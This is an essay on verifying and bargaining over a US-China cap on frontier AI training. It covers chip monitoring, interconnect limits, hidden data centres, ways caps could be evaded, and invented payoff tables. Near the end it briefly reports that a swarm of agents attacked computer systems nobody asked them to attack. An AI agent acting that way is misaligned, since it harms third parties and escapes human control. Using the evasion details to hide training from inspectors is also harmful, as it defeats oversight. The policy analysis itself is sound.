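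A narrower treaty would need a way to show that a data centre was not training a forbidden model, ideally without revealing what else it was doing. Two studies describe most of the options.

Baker and colleagues divide the job into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that the models involved have the properties their developers claim, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. They propose six independent layers of evidence:

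- security features inside chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use, combined with reruns of some of the declared work
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence gathering

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering need little new technology and give access to a site only through the people who work there, but a small, loyal team might keep a secret. The technical layers could give stronger evidence, but they would require direct access to machines that may be serving thousands of customers. Baker and colleagues would apply them only to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This threshold would exempt a factory running its own small model but cover a large cloud service that many factories share.

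*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* looks more closely at how to verify that no large training run has taken place. In one method, the operator lists every job its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample in a data centre both sides trust. The operator then shows that the chip time left unaccounted for is too short for a forbidden run. This method restricts neither prize, but it requires a record of everyone's work.

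Another method limits the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Engineers could link 128 chips closely together but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. This method comes closest to restricting only the pursuit of the most advanced models. Inspections would also reveal little, since inspectors would need to look at cables rather than code. The method may not remain effective, because researchers are finding ways to train models across distant sites with less communication.

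### Whether a narrow cap would suit both theories

The obvious compromise is to cap only the largest training runs. This would limit the activity that worries the side that fears a decisive model, while the side that wants applications could go on building them from existing models and from new models below the cap. Inspectors would visit a few very large data centres and leave farms, hospitals and phone makers alone. The two governments would not need to agree on what AI is worth, because the cap would restrict an activity that only one of them valued highly.

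This argument is strongest for a short agreement with a high cap. Companies and public services have not yet made full use of existing models, so a government focused on spreading AI through the economy would lose little at first from a pause at the frontier, but its losses would grow over time. Under China's "AI+" policy, frontier research is a way to supply better applications, and a cap that lasted for many years would eventually hold those back.

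The compromise runs into trouble sooner where training and use share the same chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a state that says it is only serving customers has to prove it. Researchers are still working out how a state could do so. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, uses recordings of the electric current an Nvidia H200 draws during training, serving and other work, including training hidden inside declared serving.

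Even with perfect measurements, a country that builds many data centres for its factories could start a huge training run at short notice. A rival may see what the builder considers ordinary growth as preparation to break the treaty. The draft superintelligence treaty therefore includes the power to cap chip production. A government that expects AI to give one country a decisive advantage is likely to ask for such a cap, while one that expects AI's value to come from wide use across the economy is likely to refuse.

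Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task, is also hard to classify. A hospital or factory may need it, but developers can also use further training to make a general model much more capable. The draft treaty separates the two uses by the amount of computation involved. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unmonitored, would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. At that rate, a company using unmonitored chips could reach the treaty's limit for further training, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, in about ten weeks and then exceed it. Preventing this would mean monitoring smaller clusters, which more ordinary businesses own.

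A model can also become more capable without further training if its operator gives it more computing power when it answers, so that it can reason for longer or try many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which this extra computing cuts the training needed for a capability from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>24</sup>. A model trained right at the draft treaty's limit could then match one trained with a hundred times as much computing.

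If use can substitute for training, a government that fears frontier AI has to worry about use as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning every prompt to an AI model and every response to catch forbidden AI research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, the scan would have to cover nearly every cluster. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could tie each pass through a model to a specific chip and time, and check that operators ran only approved models for permitted purposes. A government that values AI for its uses would see this as foreign monitoring of its whole economy.

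Limits on how AI is used might not work. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI in use. Companies already operate the underlying technology for 15 of them, but he finds none adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the models itself.

The superintelligence treaty was drafted in the hope of avoiding most of this by acting early. According to the August 2025 draft, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being used, but inspection would become harder once they could. That judgement is probably out of date. By November 2026, Anthropic was already applying its own limit to how quickly its models could help build their successors.

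A cap also becomes less narrow as training methods improve, because it has to cover smaller training runs. If the computing needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the power of roughly 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it has traced most of the rest to an owner. Intelligence agencies could do better, but the frontier-minded side would still have to keep asking for lower limits and more inspections,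 while the other side expected the limits to loosen.

Daley examines a weaker deal in which states would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let inspectors monitor them, but would not cap them. Each side would give up only the chance to surprise the other. Daley thinks this could appeal to two governments that doubt a short lead would last, but not to a leading state that expects a lasting monopoly. A government that cares mainly about applications would find the deal much less burdensome than a cap, though it would still have to let inspectors check that its other data centres were not training models in secret.

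## What each side gives up and what it could be paid

The United States would probably give up more than China under a cap on the largest training runs. The two countries can still trade concessions if each cares little about what the other wants most.

### Gains from wanting different things

*Dealcrafting* (Lax and Sebenius, 2002) advises negotiators to look for complementary differences as well as common ground. One of its examples is the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied and Egypt wanted back. No boundary line suited both governments. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so they could agree on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag without either adopting the other's priorities.

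Different forecasts can also help two sides reach a deal. Suppose the owner of a company expects it to grow quickly, a buyer doubts this, and they cannot agree on a price. The buyer can pay a fixed sum now and more later if the company does well. The owner expects to receive the later payment and so values it highly, while the buyer expects to pay little of it.

*Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, 2013), an American Political Science Association task force report, gives diplomats similar advice. Each party should gain on the issues that matter more to it and give way on those that matter less. People often miss these trades because they assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Up to 60 per cent of participants can make this mistake.

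The two theories of AI value seem well suited to such a trade. A frontier-minded government could offer chips and good models to a diffusion-minded one that agrees to stay away from the frontier.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They show how each government values a mutual cap on frontier training relative to an unrestrained race. We assume that China holds the diffusion theory and places no value on American restraint.

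| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Own restraint | −60 | −10 |
| The other side's restraint | +40 | 0 |
| Lower risk of an accident | +30 | +5 |
| **Cap alone** | **+10** | **−5** |
| Chip access, if Washington thinks it costs little | −8 | +30 |
| **Cap with cheap chip access** | **+2** | **+25** |
| Chip access, if Washington thinks chips lead to the prize | −50 | +30 |
| **Cap with costly chip access** | **−40** | **+25** |

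China refuses the cap if offered nothing else, because it would gain even less than the little it would give up. If the United States also offers access to advanced chips and counts that as a loss of 8, both sides gain overall. The package fails if the United States counts the loss as 50.

A smaller package might still work. Suppose China's gain and Washington's loss from chip access both rise in proportion to the number of chips. China needs at least a sixth of the original amount to make up its loss of 5. Washington would lose 50 from the full amount, so it can accept up to a fifth. Any amount between a sixth and a fifth would satisfy both. If Washington put its loss from the full amount above 60, no amount would satisfy both.

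The trade is hardest when the payment is the thing whose value is disputed. A government that believes computing power leads to a decisive prize will be the most eager to buy its rival's restraint but the least willing to pay for it in chips. Money or lower tariffs would avoid this problem. If the units in the table were money, any payment to China between 5 and 10 would work.

It is also doubtful that China values American restraint at zero, since its state security minister has warned about advanced American models. If Beijing valued that restraint at only 5, it would break even on the cap without any payment. It would have good reason not to admit this, because doing so would weaken its case for being paid.

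Real governments may not have numbers this definite. A veteran trade negotiator quoted in Mansbridge and Martin said most negotiators do not know their own bottom lines.

### When China's restraint is worth little

The example assumes that China would race if there were no deal. The planning documents described earlier suggest that it might not, or not soon. If Washington believed this, it might value China's restraint at 5 instead of 40. The cap alone would then leave the United States with −60 + 5 + 30 = −25, so it would refuse even a deal with no terms on chips.

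If preventing a Chinese race that was certain to happen is worth 40, a value of 5 corresponds to a one-in-eight chance that China would race. Washington would have to put that chance at 75 per cent or more for the cap alone to be worthwhile. If the deal also meant giving up chips worth 8, the minimum would rise to 95 per cent.

China therefore has conflicting incentives. To win concessions in return for restraint, it has to look like it would otherwise race to the frontier, but looking like it only wants better factories helps it persuade Washington to relax export controls. If a government really holds the diffusion theory, the concession it can most easily trade may be a promise not to do something it never planned to do, and a well-informed negotiator would offer little in return.

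A conditional promise could be worth more. China might agree to a cap that applies only once some country's models pass a set level of ability. If Beijing thinks that level is decades away and Washington thinks it is three years away, Beijing gives up little in its own view, while Washington gets valuable insurance against a late Chinese entry into the race. This resembles the sale of the company, where the optimist receives the part of the payment that depends on the forecast. But Beijing would have to keep its promise just when it had learned that frontier AI was more valuable than it had thought.

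### Holding out for better terms

Even if several deals would benefit both sides, they may spend years arguing over which one to sign. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this as a contest of endurance. Two states prefer either of two deals to none, but each favors a different one. Each holds out, though the delay hurts both, until one gives in. They then have to enforce the deal.

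Scholars had generally argued that cooperation is easier when states care a lot about the future, because the threat of losing future benefits deters cheating. Fearon accepts this but shows that it also makes bargaining harder. The longer a deal lasts, the more a state gains over time from better terms, so the longer it is worth waiting for them. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is

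(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* − *y* is the yearly difference between the better and worse deal, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are what each state loses per year without a deal, and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, the difference is 1, each state loses 5 per year and *r* is 10 per cent, so the average delay is one year. If *r* falls to 2 per cent, the average delay is five years.

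In another version, each state knows how much it loses by waiting but not how much the other loses. The state that loses less holds out longer and gets its preferred deal. With losses between 1 and 2 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state whose loss is 1.8 gives in after about 14 months, while one whose loss is 1.2 is prepared to wait 11 years. Waiting also lets a state show that it can manage without a deal, which it cannot show just by saying so.

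This would favour the government that is less afraid of the race. If Washington came to believe that unrestrained development might end in catastrophe and Beijing did not, each month without a deal would worry Washington more than Beijing, and Beijing could hold out for better terms.

But a government that is ahead in a race may also think it can wait. In a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon uses the memo to argue that the early nuclear arms race was partly a dispute over terms, as well as a problem of verification. An American official could reason the same way about chips today, while a Chinese official could expect the gap to close. If each thought time was on its side,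 both would wait for better terms.

Under the frontier theory, countries have reasons both to delay in this way and to settle quickly. If a treaty would fix which country leads for decades, they have reason to hold out for better terms. But if superintelligence is only a few years away, they have little time to do so. A short-term agreement would reduce the incentive to delay, though the parties would have to bargain again at each renewal.

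The model's main limitation is that it allows only two deals. When states can offer compromises, Fearon finds no clear theoretical answer to whether longer-lasting deals take longer to reach. Negotiators would have many compromises available, because caps and quantities of chips are easy to adjust. Fearon also finds that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce, so long bargaining over terms might be an encouraging sign that they expect the deal to be enforceable.

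### Chips as payment

Chips have advantages as payment. Officials can count them, and the seller can deliver them in batches, sending each one only if the buyer has kept the agreement. They are also useful in almost every field that China's "AI+" policy covers.

But Washington has already sold some of this access for money. In 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. Later that year it approved the more powerful H200, which was at least a generation ahead of China's best technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50 per cent of the proceeds, that he countered with 15, and that they settled on 25 (Cameron,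 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). China promised no restraint in return. Washington cannot offer the same access again in exchange for a cap, so it would have to offer newer chips, larger quantities or a more dependable supply.

American politicians disagree about the cost, much as the two versions of the example differ. Trump saw the H200 sales as an opportunity for the United States. The Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi had objected to the earlier H20 arrangement, saying export controls "aren't bargaining chips". If power changed hands in Washington while a treaty was in force, the estimated cost could rise from 8 to 50.

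Beijing's import limits also make it unclear how much the chips are worth to China. By May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but none had received any (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*). In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was set to allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of training chips. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

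These small purchases suggest that the H200 is worth much less to Beijing than the +30 in the example. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips, or it may have valued the chips but distrusted the supply, with some reason. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington introduced new limits on China's access to AI chips in November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The same week, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China altogether. Washington's promise to license a sale does not guarantee that a private company will make it. To make the offer credible, the American government might have to buy the chips itself and deliver them.

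The United States has the opposite worry, that it cannot take back chips it has delivered. If the treaty collapsed, China could use them to train frontier models. The chips would also shorten the time a secret programme needed to catch up, so the treaty would require more inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the United States might not need a treaty, at least for a while, if strong export controls and tight security around its models preserved its lead. An official who believed this would see selling chips as giving up the best alternative to a treaty.

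The same study recommends early work on chips that can run models but not train them. These might be the closest thing in AI to the demilitarised Sinai, because China would get computing power for its factories and hospitals while the United States would keep most of the protection it wants. The chips would solve less of the problem if running a model for longer can substitute for training, as some of the evidence discussed earlier suggests.

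### Payments on other subjects

Negotiators can offer concessions on another subject instead of on AI, which is called issue linkage. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) found that adding an issue can create or widen the range of possible agreements, but can also narrow or eliminate it.

The United States and China already link export controls on chips with those on minerals. In 2025 China answered American chip restrictions with export controls on rare earths, which temporarily paralysed some American factories and forced Trump to cut tariffs, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. A truce followed in October. After the new American chip limits of November 2026, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony but kept the option to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip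 retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

This arrangement needs little trust, because each government can stop supplying the other if it is unhappy with what it receives. An AI treaty could work the same way, with China supplying minerals and the United States supplying chips. But a quarrel over tariffs could then end a cap on dangerous AI systems even if both sides still wanted the cap.

Linkage can also require concessions that neither side will make. Weisiger gives the example of American officials who want nuclear arms control with Russia, but not if it means helping Russia win in Ukraine. Russian officials may want to save arms control as leverage for talks about Ukraine. He thinks some members of Congress would oppose any concession a president made to get such a deal. Linkage can affect even a crisis hotline, because the more Americans stress its importance, the more useful it may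 be for China to show resolve by not answering. Chinese negotiators reportedly raised chip controls in the 2024 talks on AI, and could in principle raise Taiwan too. Washington would almost certainly refuse to make concessions on Taiwan in exchange for a cap.

### Older models and a share of the profits

The United States could offer access to American models instead of chips. Older models might suit a government that wants AI for its economy, and sharing them would give up less of the American lead than sharing the newest ones. But the offer might be worth little if Chinese laboratories are only six to nine months behind, because their own models may soon be as good as any that Washington would share.

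The form of access matters too. If Washington handed over a model's weights, it could not take them back, so China would be sure of keeping them but the United States would have no further leverage. If American companies ran the models and let Chinese customers use them over the internet, Washington could cut off the service after a violation. But it could also do so for any other reason, and Chinese companies would have to send their data to American servers. Beijing already worries about depending on American chips and would probably value this kind of access much less. Releasing weights in stages, with each new set depending on continued compliance, would give both sides some protection.

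Benefit sharing would divide a prize that only one country can win by giving China part of the wealth that AI creates. It works badly when the two countries disagree about whether that wealth will exist. Suppose the United States promises to pay 100 if AI transforms its economy. If Washington thinks this is 60 per cent likely, it expects to pay 60. If Beijing thinks it is 10 per cent likely, it expects to receive 10. Washington therefore expects to pay six times what Beijing expects to receive, whereas in the sale of the company the gap ran the other way.

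A sceptical China would be better off with a smaller, fixed payment now. Benefit sharing would make more sense if both governments believed in the prize, but a country with a decisive advantage could stop paying, and nobody could make it resume. A cap would also delay some of the profits meant to fund the payments.

### Inspecting only the leader

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an American company, working with its government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build far more capable ones, and threatens war. To avoid war, the two countries agree to let inspectors check that American development is moving slowly. The inspectors check China much less because it has so little computing power.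 China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of American economic growth.

One-directional inspection could be valuable to China and would spare it most of the risk of foreign inspectors. The United States would bear that risk, and its data centres would hold the secrets most worth stealing. Americans would fear that inspectors would spy, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did during the Cold War. He dismissed an American assurance to the contrary, comparing inspectors to a mouse in a room with cheese (Fearon).

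The United States would keep to a lopsided agreement only if it thought having no deal would be even worse. Fearon's model implies that such an agreement is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break it, unless having no deal would be very bad for that state. In the scenario, the threat of war makes having no deal that bad. If the threat stopped being believable, the United States would have much less reason to let the inspectors stay.

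Compensating China with chips would also weaken the case for inspecting only one side, because the United States would want inspectors in China too as China's computing power grew. Giving China older models would carry less of this risk, although China would need chips to run them.

The scenario requires Beijing to take superintelligence seriously, because a government that saw AI only as a useful industrial technology would not risk a nuclear war to slow an American laboratory. If Beijing did take it seriously, the value China places on American restraint in the worked example would rise from 0 to something very large, and China would sign without being paid. A continuing supply of older models might still be worth including, because it would give Beijing something to lose if it later left the agreement.

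## How offers of restraint are read, and what happens when beliefs change

When a government proposes a limit on frontier AI, other governments can infer that it sees a great prize, a great danger or both in the technology, because it would hardly spend diplomatic effort on something it considered unimportant. A government that had doubted the value of frontier AI might react by trying harder to build it. But a country in the lead also gains from any limit that holds its rivals in place, so other governments may instead conclude that the proposer wants to stay ahead.

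### What an offer reveals

Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to fear a catastrophe or to want to hold China down. The table gives invented probabilities that each kind of American government would make each of three offers.

| Offer | Chance if Washington is fearful | Chance if Washington wants to contain China | Beijing's new estimate that Washington is fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
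| A cap on both countries | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| A cap, plus tighter limits on China's access to chips | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| A cap, with Chinese inspectors admitted to American sites first | 20% | 2% | 91% |

Beijing started at even odds on whether the other government was fearful or only wanted to contain China. After each offer, its new estimate that the government is fearful is the chance that a fearful government would make that offer, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that a government bent on containment would make it. Beijing learns very little from an offer of a plain cap, since both kinds of government would like one. It learns a great deal from an offer to admit inspectors first, because a government that only wanted to contain China would almost never do that.

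A real proposer can have both motives, and the best-known proposal of 2026 did.

### Why many Chinese writers see containment

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) set out three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the industry could do this without giving up the American lead. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years (quoted in People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's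 China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down.

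Amodei's position is consistent if a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, as he believes. But it is a poor offer to China, which would accept limits and get neither chips nor a chance to catch up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI development in order to bring about a mutual deal. Such a threat fits the fearful reading only if the restrictions would end once China signed. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like to Beijing if Washington kept restricting China's access to computing power.

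Amodei does not speak for the American government, either. The day after his essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official who wanted to know what Washington believed had to decide how much weight to give each man.

Chinese writers also suspect commercial motives. Anthropic had already called in June 2026 for a way to slow or pause frontier development if other leading laboratories did the same. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that three days before the call, the company had filed confidentially to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic's evidence of danger, such as the statement that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its newly merged code, was also evidence of its technical lead. The company made no clear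 commitment to slow its own work, and it released two new models five days after the call. The paper adds that Anthropic works closely with American intelligence agencies, and that its refusal to support mass surveillance protects only Americans.

Some of this is weak evidence of bad faith. Anthropic had said that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little, so releasing new models was consistent with its proposal. A warning can also be true even if the company that issues it profits from it. The Fudan researchers took much of their case from Americans, including David Sacks and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Beijing can therefore distrust the offer for reasons American critics have already given, without needing a distinctively Chinese theory of AI.

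The history of American restrictions makes the containment reading more plausible. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces them to the first Trump administration, which put the telecommunications company Huawei on an export blacklist. In May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper advising Washington to take tougher measures to slow China's AI. Liang and Hu (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. In June, Washington demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Wang and Zhang (2026) compared this demand to Cold War tactics in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*.

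People who distrust an offer of restraint may still believe in the danger. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. But she has also written, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that AI could help small groups misuse biology and that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. She might be more receptive to a proposal from a different source or on different terms.

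### Why Americans doubt that China is uninterested in AGI

American officials have a similar problem when Chinese experts say that Beijing cares about applications and not AGI. Beijing wants looser export controls, so it would have reason to say this even if it were untrue.

Some Chinese descriptions of the policy are also ambiguous. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. This is true of the Five-Year Plan only if its disputed phrase means "general-purpose AI". But Lu also describes a Chinese path to AGI, which relies on computing networks, data and wide use instead of a bet on the most advanced models. He presents the "AI + manufacturing" plan as a way to build skills that AGI will need. Lu is trying to show that the two countries have made different, rational choices, but an American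 who already suspected a hidden AGI programme could read him as confirming it.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip software at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. He kept helping to build it because he thought other companies would build it anyway. He also wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it to everyone. The post shows that belief in superhuman AI exists in China and that distrust of American companies can be a reason to race, though one employee's blog is no guide to state policy.

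If China really had no interest in reaching AGI first, that might not reassure Washington either. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that China might be a "fast follower". It would let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what it could from their work, partly by spying, and then try to put the technology to better use. Such a China would have little reason to attack American laboratories, but it would not be indifferent to AGI. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. An American could take such efforts as a sign of this strategy. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many companies use the same technique.

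### When talking should narrow a disagreement

In the worked examples so far, the two sides have mostly disagreed about what the good is worth. They can also disagree about who would win it, which does more damage to a deal.

In the original example, both sides thought A would win a contest with probability 0.6. Suppose A now thinks its chance is 0.8 and values the good at 1,000, while B still thinks A's chance is 0.6 and values the good at 100. A expects 0.8 × 1,000 − 10 = 790 from a contest, so it will not accept a share below 0.79. B will concede at most 0.7, so no deal is possible.

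A deal is possible only if

*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *c*/*v*<sub>A</sub> + *c*/*v*<sub>B</sub>

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning. The right-hand side is the width of the bargaining range when the estimates agree. If both sides value the good at 100, a deal can survive a gap of 20 percentage points between their estimates. If A values it at 1,000 and B at 100, the limit is 11 points, and if both value it at 1,000, it is only 2. Two governments that both believed in a decisive prize would therefore need to agree almost exactly about who was likely to win it.

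Whether talks can close the gap depends on what caused it. Suppose both sides started at 0.6, and A then moved to 0.8 because of private information, such as a secret breakthrough. If A can prove the breakthrough, B's estimate also rises to 0.8 and the disagreement disappears. B will then concede up to 0.9, so any share between 0.79 and 0.9 suits both. If A is instead more confident because it has a different view of how AI develops, B can hear all of A's evidence, decide that A is wrong and still refuse to concede more than 0.7.

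The economist Robert Aumann stated the hopeful case mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He considered two people who start with the same beliefs and then receive different private information. If their resulting estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, know that the other knows them, and so on, the estimates must be equal. If someone started with the same beliefs as me and now disagrees, they must have seen something I have not, so we should both adjust our estimates.

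Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay applied this reasoning to war in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). They argue that a common explanation for war, that both sides expected to win, is incomplete if both sides started with the same beliefs and either could have chosen peace. Each would know that the other was also willing to fight. That suggests the other has its own evidence that it would win, so each should become less confident.

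Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar objected in 2011 that a state usually cannot choose peace by itself, because it needs terms the other side will accept. Mutual optimism can therefore still lead to war. The objection seems to apply to AI too, since neither Washington nor Beijing can end a race alone.

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the assumption that states start with the same beliefs. In their model, two states disagree about their chances of winning even though neither has private information. They learn nothing from each other's offers, because each already knows what the other thinks and considers it mistaken. They learn from battles, whose results both can see, and settle once fighting has brought their beliefs close enough together. For AI, the equivalent would be racing until events showed who was right. That could take too long,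 since under the frontier theory the most convincing evidence would be that one side had won.

The dispute over AI looks at least partly like the one Smith and Stam describe. Asia Society puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, and argues that models are becoming interchangeable goods in a market that no one will win outright. Anthropic's May paper described a future in which the United States kept a lead of 12 to 24 months and set the rules for AI. Even if both accepted the same estimate of today's gap, Asia Society could conclude that export controls were failing to secure a victory that no country could have, and Anthropic could conclude that Washington should tighten them before it was too late. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence to religious faith. The comparison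 is unfair to Anthropic's arguments, but it does fit a disagreement that more data may not settle.

A country's theory of AI value can also make it optimistic about winning. In the American theory, the country with the most chips will win, while in the Chinese theory factories and electricity matter more. Each country leads by its own measure, so each has reason to expect to win. This optimism is harmless if each wants only its own kind of success, since both could have it. But if both think the race will decide which of them is more powerful, they won't reach a deal, because each will hold out for the terms a likely winner would get.

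### When a sceptic changes its mind

A deal can also fail after the two sides sign it. Suppose A and B again agree that A's chance is 0.6, and they sign a deal that gives A a share of 0.65. B values the good at 100, so its share is worth 35, which is more than the 30 it expects from a contest. Later B comes to value the good at 1,000. Its share is now worth 350, but a contest is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390, so B wants to leave.

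When A and B signed, any share for A between 0.59 and 0.70 suited both sides, but only a share between 0.59 and 0.61 would still have done so after B changed its mind. The harder A bargains while B is sceptical, the less likely the deal is to last. If Washington expected Beijing to take superintelligence seriously within a few years, it would have reason to offer better terms than a sceptical Beijing demanded.

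The amount of inspection could also turn out to be wrong. A treaty designed to deter a state that doubts AI's value might not deter that state once it becomes convinced of it, and the other side might not notice the change.

Beliefs about AI can change quickly, even among the best informed. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 and that he had become convinced of the need for a slowdown only in "the last few months". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. A government might revise its views just as fast, as the reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suggests. The Fudan researchers expect frontier models to pass through several generations while governments negotiate a pause.

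Disappointment with AI could also end a deal. If the United States stopped believing that AI would bring a decisive advantage, it would be less tempted to cheat, but it might also see no reason to keep compensating China for its restraint.

Treaties have standard ways of dealing with such changes. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A legal exit gives a government that has changed its mind an alternative to cheating and gives the other side a warning. The value of that warning depends on how fast the departing state could move. With the catch-up times from Gan's example, six months' notice would give a halted leader 18 months before the other country drew level if that country left at the start of a pause, but just under 12 months if it left after two years. This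 holds only if inspectors stay until the notice period ends.

A short agreement does not require governments to predict as far ahead. Beijing might accept a one-year cap because it was confident that nothing decisive would happen in a year, and Washington might accept it as better than nothing. But a state caught cheating near the end of a deal loses little if the deal collapses, so the temptation to cheat grows as the expiry date approaches. And if China had renewed a cap four times and then declined, American officials would probably take the refusal as a sign that it had discovered something.

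Review clauses let the parties change the terms without ending the deal. They work well when new evidence moves both sides in the same direction. When the parties interpret the evidence differently, the review may end in disagreement. Keeping the cap in force would then favour the side that fears frontier AI, while letting it lapse would favour the side that wants to build it. As a compromise, the treaty could keep the cap for a fixed period after a failed review, while both sides prepare for its end.

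### Visible progress and shared estimates of risk

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the long, unclear period before AGI, when states must guess what their rivals can do. She thinks that faster development could be safer if others could watch it through published test results, information about new models and signs of how much computing power each developer uses. She does not ask for inspectors or published code. She also proposes that governments and companies use compatible simulations to forecast how a crisis might unfold, and writes that in such conditions "aligning forecasts becomes more important than aligning intentions".

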